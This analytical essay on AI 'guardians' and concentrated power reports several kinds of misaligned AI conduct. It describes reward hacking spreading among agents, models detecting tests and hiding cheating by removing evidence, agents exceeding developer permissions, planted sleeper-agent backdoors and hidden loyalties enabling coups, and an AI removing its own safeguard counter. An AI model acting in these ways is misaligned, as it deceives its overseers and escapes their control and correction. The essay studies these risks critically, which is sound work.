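Training could also teach a guardian only to please whoever graded it. Its good behaviour might then end once it no longer had a grader, or once it could control the grading.

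Dividing the work among many wardens, as Leitl described, would not necessarily help. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that among AI agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating on a task is much less serious than tyranny, and future systems may resist bad examples better. But having wardens watch one another works only if honest wardens correct corrupt ones, and in these experiments cheating often spread to the honest agents instead. AI agents also repeatedly went beyond what their developers had permitted outside experiments in 2026, sometimes on other people's computers.

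Testing could not establish the reliability that a guardian would need. When a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After a thousand perfect tests, the system might therefore still fail in up to about three of every thousand decisions. If the guardian made one decision per second for each of 8.2 billion people, it would make about 700 trillion decisions a day. To show with the same confidence that it would average fewer than one mistake a day, testers would need about 2,100 trillion tests in a row without a mistake, which is as many decisions as the guardian would make in three days.

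Most of the guardian's mistakes would be small, such as refusing to let someone pick up their own umbrella, and it could correct many of them. The dangerous mistakes would come from a fault in its goals. For finding such a fault, how closely the tests resemble the real situation matters more than how many there are, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the tests. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reports that the latest models can usually tell when they are being tested, and that they may hide misconduct from an evaluator, for example by cheating on a coding test and then removing the evidence.

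Mathematical proof could in principle do better than testing, as it does for the small operating system seL4. But that proof shows that the code follows an exact specification, and nobody has an exact specification of harm.

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a simpler precaution for the period before an AI became superintelligent. A counter would record how many improvements the AI had made to itself since its programmers last checked it. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers at 50,000, and would shut down at 51,000. He called this "only a makeshift safeguard". An AI that understood its own code could notice and remove the counter, so beyond a certain point safeguards would work only if the AI agreed with them. People could use such a counter to keep a guardian from growing too fast, but not to control it once it had grown.

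### Yudkowsky's change of course

Yudkowsky now opposes building superintelligence at all. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues for an international ban, he writes that humanity doesn't currently know how to build something vastly smarter than itself safely. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not get a second try if a superintelligence went wrong. It might also hide its intentions until it was ready to act. He singles out Musk, who he says plans to build a superintelligence that values truth and will therefore keep humans alive as a source of it. Even if that plan worked, the guardian would protect people only as long as it found them informative.

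His new position is consistent with the Sysop Scenario, which always depended on somebody building a friendly superintelligence. He is now far more pessimistic about that happening. In 2001 he called friendly AI the best challenge to confront first, since success would help with every other dangerous technology, and he thought it hopeless to try to stop a technology entirely. He now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They would gather the specialized chips that AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and would be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

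A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objected that the book had not settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of disaster. It applies equally to anyone who promises that a superintelligence would act as guardian, since they would need to know that people can solve alignment.

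Yudkowsky openly says that his ban rests on force. He defends it by saying that lawful force is predictable and that people can avoid it by obeying known rules. One could say the same of the Sysop's "illegal operation" error, which would be even more predictable and would injure nobody. The ban has the advantage that people already know how to inspect buildings and count chips. But it has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all the others. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that one aggressor among many powers would be enough to ruin the peace, and he wanted a superintelligence to watch for it. He now gives that task to governments, which would have to find every hidden data centre for as long as the ban lasted.

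## Judging the harm that concentrated power can do

Yudkowsky's ban would need inspectors and, as a last resort, bombers, while the Sysop would need control of the solar system's matter. Plans like these give somebody an enormous advantage over everyone else, because stopping an attack takes much the same abilities as carrying one out. To prevent a stabbing, a system has to find the people involved, decide which of them is dangerous, and overpower that person before anyone can interfere, and a secret police force could use the same system on dissidents.

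A government could gain this advantage through its army and police. A company could gain it by making the AI that armies and police forces depend on. A small group inside either could also gain it, such as a president's closest aides or a few engineers who control a model's training. An AI could also keep the advantage for itself. These cases can overlap, since anyone who uses an AI to seize a country has to trust the AI to give them control.

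### Why rulers have needed other people

Nobody has ever been strong enough to rule a country alone. Several writers on AI expect this to change, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, and workers to pay for it all.
2. These people can refuse. They can also stall, leak plans, strike or emigrate.
3. Rulers who expect refusals demand less, or buy support with rights and public services.
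4. AI and robots learn to do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers.
5. Refusals then cost rulers little, so rulers have less reason to hold back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. It compares a future automated state to today's "rentier states", which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

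Suppose a crackdown makes people 30 percent less productive. Labour now earns about 60 percent of American national income, so the crackdown would cost the country roughly 18 percent of its income. If machines did nearly all the work and labour earned only 5 percent, the same crackdown would cost 1.5 percent.

Soldiers have sometimes decided a country's future by refusing orders. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly moved slowly and avoided force, and legislators voted the order down within hours.

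But when someone refuses an order, rulers can often find someone else who will obey. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. The historian Christopher Browning describes a worse case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland ordered nearly 500 men to shoot Jewish women, children and old people, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at first. Automation would remove a real check on rulers, people's ability to refuse orders, but that check failed in some of the worst cases.

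### How AI could help a few people seize a country

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take power, even in an established democracy. They describe three sources of danger.

AI systems could be loyal to an institution's leaders. Soldiers in a democracy usually swear to uphold the law or the constitution, and they can recognize an order that breaks it. A head of state might insist that military AI obey all of his or her orders, and justify this as ordinary discipline.

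AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone with access to a model's training might teach it to behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person. If the army bought the model, that person would have a secret force. The force might not need to be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. As AI takes over more AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build.

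Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. The leaders of one project might have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could run many thousands of copies to do work that would otherwise take a huge human staff, who might find out what it was for.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so this is a forecast. The part about hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Writing bad code on cue is much simpler than plotting for a hidden master, but the experiment shows that developers can plant behaviour that survives later training.

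Copying an AI also changes how likely a plot is to leak. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. Now suppose 100 copies of one AI do the work instead, and the model has the same 3 percent chance of refusing and warning others. The copies will probably all make the same choice, so the plot stays secret about 97 percent of the time.

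The same fact could help the defenders. If developers trained the model to refuse such orders and the training worked, every copy would refuse, and the plotters could not look for a more obedient one as the Chinese leadership did in 1989. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's safeguards rely partly on this:

- Developers and governments adopt rules against using AI for coups, and developers train models to follow those rules whoever gives the order.
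- Independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security stops anyone from tampering with the training.
- Military AI has to obey the law, and no small group controls enough of it to overpower the rest.
- Governments buy AI from several suppliers and share powerful systems among several independent bodies.

These are sensible precautions, but someone has to enforce them, and the officials best placed to do so may work for the person planning the coup. The last precaution also gives more people access to dangerous tools.

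In his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan called it highly implausible that the first group to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to itself for long enough to take over the world. Whether he is right depends on how fast the technology advances. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

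### How many people governments have killed

The best-known estimate of how many people governments have murdered comes from R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist. He called these killings "democide", which includes genocide, massacres, executions and deadly forced labour, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) put the total for 1900 to 1987 at 169,198,000, or about 1.9 million a year. That is roughly three times the number of people who now die each year from homicide and organized violence together.

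In *20th Century Democide*, R. J. Rummel wrote, "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He argued that the more power a government has, the more it can act on its leaders' whims, and the more it will murder people and start wars.

Rummel later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million deaths. A note on his website adds 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 and another 50 million in colonies, where he had previously counted only 870,000. Historians had already documented the famine, but he had not counted it as murder. Under the narrow definition of violence used here, its victims count only where officials took food by force or starved people on purpose.

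The table compares his figures for three regimes with the ones Caplan uses, which come mostly from *The Black Book of Communism* (1999).

| Regime | Rummel | Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 61.9 million | About 20 million |
| Communist China | 76.7 million, including the famine | 65 million |
| Nazi Germany | 20.9 million | 25 million |

The largest disagreement is over the Soviet Union. Rummel attributed about 39 million deaths to its forced-labour system, but archives opened after 1991 record fewer than 2 million deaths in the camps under Stalin. The archives leave out some victims, such as dying prisoners whom the camps released, but these omissions are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

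Critics also object to Rummel's method. He collected published estimates, many of them from the Cold War, and chose a figure between the high and low ones. This works badly if most of the estimates are too high. In 2004, the historian Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found that Rummel had relied on unreliable sources and greatly overstated the killing. A total like 169,198,000 therefore looks far more exact than it is.

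His claim about power is more secure than his totals, but it also has a weakness. Scholars often include police terror in the definition of a totalitarian regime, which makes it unsurprising that such regimes kill many people.

Newer research avoids some of this by measuring the form of government separately from the killing. Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. These crises were about three and a half times as likely to lead to such killing in autocracies as in democracies. Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman (2007), using the Uppsala programme's data for 1989 to 2004, also found that autocratic governments killed more civilians. But in most years rebels killed more civilians than governments, which killed relatively few people except in a handful of years with mass killings, such as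 1994 in Rwanda.

A government can therefore go decades without a massacre and then commit an enormous one, so, as with war, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. The data also include terrible harm done by groups without a state. The Rapid Support Forces, which carried out the massacres around El Fasher in 2025, are a militia that Sudan's rulers had built up to protect themselves before it turned on the army.

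The colonial deaths Rummel counted fit the argument about unchecked power better than an argument about dictatorship. Some of the colonial powers were democracies at home, but the people they ruled abroad could neither vote them out nor take them to court. A protector that answers only to some of the people it controls could be dangerous to the rest in the same way.

### Why a future tyranny might not fall

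The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi rule ended after 12 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous once Stalin and Mao had died. Caplan concluded that this was mostly luck. Communist rule was very secure while millions of people starved, and reform began only when conditions were better. In his view, these regimes changed because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices needed to keep them as they were.

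He began with a passage from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which lists four ways for a ruling group to lose power.

| How rulers fall | Example | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners conquer them | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Little while strong rivals remain; everything if one power rules the world |
| The masses revolt | Romania, 1989, once the army changed sides | Automated forces would not change sides unless someone hacked or retrained them |
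| A discontented middle group replaces them | Egypt, 1952, when army officers removed the king | AI could do the officers' work |
| They lose the will to rule | Soviet Union under Gorbachev | An AI, or a leader who never died, might keep the same goals |

Caplan wrote in a 2005 Econlib post that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Better surveillance worried him less, because a government can keep a nation afraid without it by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the threat to a totalitarian regime comes from secret sceptics in its own party. Brain scans or genetic tests might find them before they rose to the top, and a treatment for ageing might have kept Stalin in power to this day.

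If each new leader has a 20 percent chance of being a reformer, a regime has only a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) of getting through five successions without a reformer taking power. A regime whose ruler never has to be replaced avoids this risk.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered enforcers made of software, which Caplan had not. Lock-in means a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. The three argued that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals almost perfectly, because computers can store many copies of the same data and correct the errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage at a given point, and the system goes by the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. With nine, it is wrong about once in 80 million.

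The institution would also have to apply its goals to situations its founders never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it could store the original minds and restart them to ask what they would want, or replace any AI that had drifted with an earlier copy. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

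The argument is that lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen. It also assumes that somebody can make an AI that reliably does what its founders intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Error correction would preserve a badly specified goal as faithfully as a good one. Progress in making AI obedient would therefore reduce the danger of an AI taking power for itself, but would make it easier to maintain a human tyranny with AI enforcers.

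MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there may be little time to prevent lock-in. At ten times the historical pace, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Courts, elections and treaties do not automatically speed up when technology does. People can leave many problems to a later, wiser generation, but not lock-in, because the first group to entrench itself could stop anyone from correcting the mistake.

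#### How likely it is

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years, and then last for at least another 1,000, at 5 percent. He also gave estimates for particular conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
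| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and governments regulate it heavily | 10% |
| Only one country is left | 25% |

By these figures, a single world government makes lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as a world that keeps its present number of countries. He thought neighbours mattered so much because officials lose faith in their own system when they see richer and freer countries. A regime can cut itself off, but it then falls behind, and its rivals may eventually overwhelm it. A regime that ruled the whole world could stagnate without that risk because it would have no rivals.

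Caplan admitted that his numbers were guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance below 1 percent, but that estimate is also very uncertain. Herb Kahler, commenting on Caplan's blog, argued that a democratic world federation with a good constitution would be harder to corrupt than Caplan supposed, because a would-be dictator could not point to a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. That would remove one common excuse, but rulers can also point to enemies at home, as Stalin did.

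A lasting tyranny might not be violent. Caplan noted that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers no longer needed brutality. Measures that count killings and assaults might then show nothing wrong, which could help the tyranny last longer.

### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments automate their offices and armies to keep up with other governments. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but together they remove the dependence on people that kept companies and governments serving human needs.

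In the milder version, life could seem better than ever. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Police systems that could predict unrest could also stop any serious protest before it started. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

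Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would only move the problem. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they depend on. If citizens depended on government payments instead, they would lose that leverage and the government would gain leverage over them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but ignore the feedback that would slow the decline, as if people would not organize to prevent a catastrophe. Past technologies depended on somebody deciding to invent them and others choosing to use them. He expects movements for and against AI, and countries that take different paths.

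People may resist losing power, which is a good reason to doubt that they would lose it smoothly. But resistance works best while governments and companies still need the people who are resisting, and it could also lead to violence. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that the mere expectation of superintelligence might cause, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

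*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether giving decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared our aims might run things better and leave us with more real control over our lives. Refusing to let it do so could even be a grave mistake. This argument is reasonable if people can check that the AI shares their aims and can take the decisions back if it turns out not to. Otherwise, they would be relying on having judged the AI's aims correctly the first time.

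Other critics expect ambitious people to prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because shareholders, executives and politicians like power and will not give it up to software if they can help it. This may well be true, but it would not help most people. It suggests that power would end up with a few humans instead of machines, which brings back the dangers of a coup.

### What one strong authority can do

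Power is not necessarily safest when everyone has an equal share. In the chapter before Caplan's in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder reach nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons. They argue that advanced nanotechnology could let many groups, and even individuals, gain the ability to kill all unprotected humans. They thought the chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane was "not small", so the number of actors who seek such weapons "must be minimized" unless someone finds an adequate defence. They also thought the technology might arrive before 2020. It did not, but their reasoning applies to any weapon of that kind and is close to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

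A strong state has also often protected people from one another. Historians attribute part of the long fall in European homicide to the growth of states. When the United States disbanded the Iraqi army in 2003, it left hundreds of thousands of armed men without jobs or commanders. The violence that followed killed far more Iraqis than the invasion had.

El Salvador is a recent example of both effects. Its official homicide rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024, or roughly 6,000 fewer killings a year. More than four-fifths of the fall came before the state of emergency that began in March 2022. Under the emergency, police and soldiers have arrested more than 80,000 people, many with little evidence, and human rights groups have recorded hundreds of deaths in custody. In 2025 the legislature abolished limits on presidential re-election. Most Salvadorans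 are now much safer from gangs but have fewer ways to stop the government if it harms them.

A rough calculation shows how reliable a worldwide protector would have to be. Suppose it prevented all of the roughly 600,000 deaths a year from homicide and organized violence. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and a quarter of the world's population is about 2 billion. If the protector had more than about one chance in 3,400 each year of killing that many people, it would kill more people on average than it saved. A larger chance would be acceptable if the possible crime were less extreme. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the assaults a protector would prevent and the freedom people might lose under it.

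Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan called this "best-case thinking" because it assumes that the inspectors will only ever look for anthrax. But keeping many independent countries can also be judged by its best case, in which none of them uses a weapon that could kill everyone.

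### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has tried to find a position between power held by one ruler and power spread among many. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". It would secure its supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries for as long as possible, and keep admitting supporters until the remaining opponents preferred joining to competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

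The plan keeps several governments in charge, so it is less dangerous than a single world ruler. But an alliance with permanent superiority would have no outside power to restrain it, and its members could stop being democracies. Amodei saw part of this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that AI tools need so few operators that they could get around the safeguards that stop democracies from turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. He wanted firm limits on such uses at home, and he named AI companies, by implication including his own, as another possible source of danger.

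In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws to restrain these companies. The companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

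David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Leading companies can benefit from rules that are expensive to follow. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. Rules that drove out smaller competitors would concentrate power in the companies they were meant to control.

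The charge identifies a real risk but does not settle whether the laws would be good. Exempting companies below a certain size would remove much of the burden on small ones. The proposals would also restrict Anthropic, since they would put outsiders in its offices and let the government stop its training runs.

Evaluators inside a laboratory might find a hidden loyalty in an AI, and the waiting period would give others some time to catch up with whoever is ahead. But these rules would do little to stop a government that wanted its own AI to obey one person. The power to block training could make that problem worse if a president used it against companies that refused to help.

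### Signs an assessor can look for

An assessor can find out who is able to stop a company or government, but cannot observe its intentions. The table lists some questions to ask about any system said to protect people.

| Question | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | Several independent bodies, which have done so in practice | Only its operator, or nobody |
| Who can inspect it? | Outsiders whom the operator did not choose, and who can publish what they find | The operator's own staff |
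| What does it do with an illegal order? | It refuses and alerts a court, whoever gave the order | It obeys whoever holds the password |
| How many people would have to cooperate to misuse it? | Many, in different institutions | A few who share one boss |
| Does anyone else have comparable technology? | Several rivals, with different designs | Nobody, or only copies of one design |
| Does the government still depend on its people? | It needs their taxes, work and votes | Most of its income and force comes from machines |
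| When does the authority end? | On a fixed date, unless a free vote renews it | When the operator decides the danger is over |

The first question involves a trade-off between protection against tyrants and protection against attackers. If any one of five bodies can switch off a protective system, a tyrant has to capture all five to keep it running, but an attacker has to capture only one to disable it. If all five have to agree to switch it off, the attacker has to capture all five and the tyrant only one. Requiring several approvals to use force, but only one to stop using it, therefore gives more protection against tyranny and less against attackers.

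Written rules are weaker evidence than a case where someone used them against the operator's wishes. For example, a court might have made the police delete data, or an inspector might have delayed a profitable product without losing their job. An assessor should also watch for changes, such as leaders dismissing inspectors, extending an emergency for the third or fourth time, or replacing officers who questioned an order with machines that cannot question orders.

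## Judging dependence on a protector no one can overrule

Suppose nobody can inspect, replace or switch off a protector that never hurts anyone and stops every murder, assault and war. By any count of injuries, the people under it are as safe from violence as people can be. But they are safe only because the protector still wants them to be, and philosophers disagree about whether that should worry them.

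### The kindly master

One argument that it should comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes its standard case. A master has a legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases, but he means well and mostly leaves them alone. Republicans think freedom must mean more than not being interfered with. Otherwise these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave would become freer as he got better at staying on his master's good side, which republicans find absurd. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

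The philosopher Philip Pettit developed this idea into a theory of freedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that you interfere with people's choices if you remove an option, make it more burdensome, mislead them about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. You dominate them if you have the power to interfere at will, whether or not you ever use it. In his example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government lets the worker speak freely at election time, but the worker still speaks only with the employer's permission.

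Pettit thinks people need enough security in important choices, such as where to live and what to say, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test, and it doesn't require complete protection. The law helps citizens pass it by protecting them from one another, but the state that enforces the law must not dominate them either. People would have no protection from a guardian that nobody could overrule, even though it protected them perfectly from one another.

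Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence and concludes that even a friendly one would enslave humanity, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". If he is right, even the best outcome would be bad, and a concern for freedom gives researchers a strong reason to stop, however likely they are to make the AI friendly.

But people are already at the mercy of powers they can't control. Someone in a country without nuclear weapons can't vote out or sue the foreign governments that could destroy it. A guardian that disarmed those governments would replace several possible masters with a single, much stronger one. Sparrow compares life under a guardian with life among equals, but people deciding whether to accept a guardian would also have to compare life under it with the life they have now.

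### Whether only the probability matters

Pettit's critics think domination is bad only because it makes interference more likely. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain that their side weighs each possible interference by how probable it would be if the person tried to act. On this view, the slave of a kind master is less free than other people because the master may lose his temper or be replaced by a crueller one. If a master were almost certain never to interfere, his slaves would have no cause for constant fear, and the critics see no reason to call them unfree.

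Carter and Shnayderman add that if the mere possibility of interference took away freedom, nobody would be free. A stranger could stab any pedestrian in the back, and a wife could kill her husband as he falls asleep. Republicans answer that the law would punish these killers, so they don't have the master's power to act with impunity. But laws need officials to enforce them. Moen (2023) points out in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that citizens therefore still depend on the wills of officials and on social norms that could change.

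Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, gives a more precise answer to the argument from probability. You are free, he says, only if interference would remain improbable even if the other person turned hostile. Here is an example with invented figures, in which neither person interferes while friendly:

| | Chance of being hostile | Chance of interfering if hostile | Overall chance |
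|---|---|---|---|
| A kind master | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| A bad-tempered neighbour, restrained by the police | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |

If freedom depends only on the overall probability of interference, the slave and the neighbour's victim are equally free. Pettit would say that only the master dominates, because his goodwill alone keeps the risk low.

Pettit also argues that if probability were all that mattered, people could free themselves by flattery. The critics have a good reply, which Moen illustrates with an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. Barry the Bully lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has flattered him. Flattery gives Ernest no new freedom, because he could always have had the apple by flattering Barry. He is still less free than someone who can eat an apple without flattering anybody.

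The remaining dispute is about a master who demands nothing and will never change. Hardly any people are like this, so the critics lose little by ignoring the case, but a friendly guardian is supposed to be such a master. If people could be certain of the guardian's motives, they would have nothing to fear, as the critics say. But they would still live by its permission, and some of them could reasonably object to that. Without that certainty, Pettit's question about what would happen if the guardian turned hostile is more useful, because an assessor can answer it without knowing what the guardian wants.

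In an ordinary state, a hostile official faces courts and colleagues who may resist. Thomas Simpson charges that a people able to control its state must also be able to dominate each of its members. Lovett and Pettit answer him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. According to Moen, they argue that where citizens stay vigilant, no group could coordinate well enough to take over the legal system. A guardian that controlled everything would not face this obstacle, because it would not need to coordinate with anyone.

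### Good motives compared with physical law

Yudkowsky attributed such worries to people's instinctive distrust of powerful minds. In December 2001, the writer Damien Broderick suggested names for the Sysop such as "Custodian" and "Steward". Yudkowsky objected that most of these words imply political or moral authority over people. He argued that a superintelligence with no interest in a person's love life is no more likely to interfere in it than if that person lived beyond the reach of any signal. He wrote that its motives could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law".

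He has a good case for "impartial", because a mind that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to take bribes or bear grudges. "Solid" is harder to defend. People rely on gravity because it has worked everywhere anyone has looked. Unlike gravity, a mind can notice that it is being tested, so one that merely wanted people's trust could build up the same record as one that deserved it. If nobody can check its motives, people can't know whether those motives are as solid as physical law.

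If the mind could change, the comparison fails even if the guardian has good motives today. A guardian that controlled all matter would succeed every time if it turned hostile, so people's safety would depend entirely on its never doing so. Pettit holds that a dominator must be aware of its power, so fixed rules with no mind behind them would escape this objection unless somebody could rewrite them.

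Yudkowsky could reply that a friendly AI would refuse to change its motives, just as a kind person would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder. That is a good reason not to expect a deliberate change, but it doesn't rule out accidental damage to the motives or a mistake in them from the start.

Sparrow thinks an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He argues that people would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that such a machine would count as an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody denies that they are agents. Luck adds that Sparrow's argument applies equally to a perfectly good God, so anyone who would like such a God to exist must reject part of it.

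This is a fair challenge to the idea that depending on a superior being is always bad, but it gives less support to building one. Engineers would have to make the guardian good and give everyone else a reason to believe it is, whereas philosophers can define God as perfectly good.

### Rost's six tests

People already accept some authorities whose work they can't fully follow, such as central banks. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether the arrangements that keep these authorities in check would also work for a superintelligence. Rost chooses a fairly favourable case, with far more limits than a Sysop would have had. The superintelligence tries to do the limited job it is given, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, must renew its mandate regularly, and have the legal right to suspend or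 dissolve it.

| Test | What it asks | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalize it? | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
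| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Fails; better institutions might help |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural because they would arise however engineers built the system. Better institutions might still fix two of them. The authority's powers would tend to grow, since legislatures would keep giving new work to whoever did the last job best, and a crisis could lead the authority to exceed its limits. Independent courts that enforced those limits might prevent this. Several superintelligences that checked one another might remove the danger of relying on one.

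Legitimacy is harder to fix. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that humans couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. Publishing the method would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help if no human could follow the reasoning.

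Non-domination fails for a similar reason. Reformers can replace officials who dominate people, or limit their powers. A superintelligence's domination comes from the gap in ability itself, so a legal right to overrule it means little if nobody is able to.

If people lost the ability to judge a superintelligence's performance, several safeguards would weaken at once, because they would all depend on that ability. A central bank's reasoning may also be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its head, compare inflation with the target, and appoint someone else. Each of these checks can work when another is weak.

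Rost's argument about legitimacy is weaker for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some effort, but anyone can check them by multiplying 83 by 97. If a superintelligence reported a hidden missile factory, it could give the location and inspectors could go and look. If it said that a harmless-looking experiment would cause a war in 20 years, inspectors might have nothing to examine. The gap in ability therefore matters much more for a guardian that acts on long-range predictions than for one that reports things people can verify.

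Rost also answers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He says the tests aren't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This is only a partial answer, because every institution he tested is run by humans. He accepts that someone might develop a more permissive standard, perhaps based on outcomes, but they would have to explain how people could judge those outcomes.

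### Guardianship and service

Plato wanted philosophers to govern. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship". In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued against it partly because no group of people has the knowledge and virtue it would require. Rost observes that a superintelligence might have the necessary knowledge. If it did, critics of guardianship would have to rely more on their other arguments.

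Dahl also argued that political decisions involve choosing between goals as well as knowing facts. Someone who knows exactly how many lives a curfew would save may still not know whether it is worth the lost freedom. He also distinguished letting experts make some decisions from giving up the final say. A patient who does everything the doctor orders can still change doctors. Both points apply to a superintelligence as much as to a philosopher.

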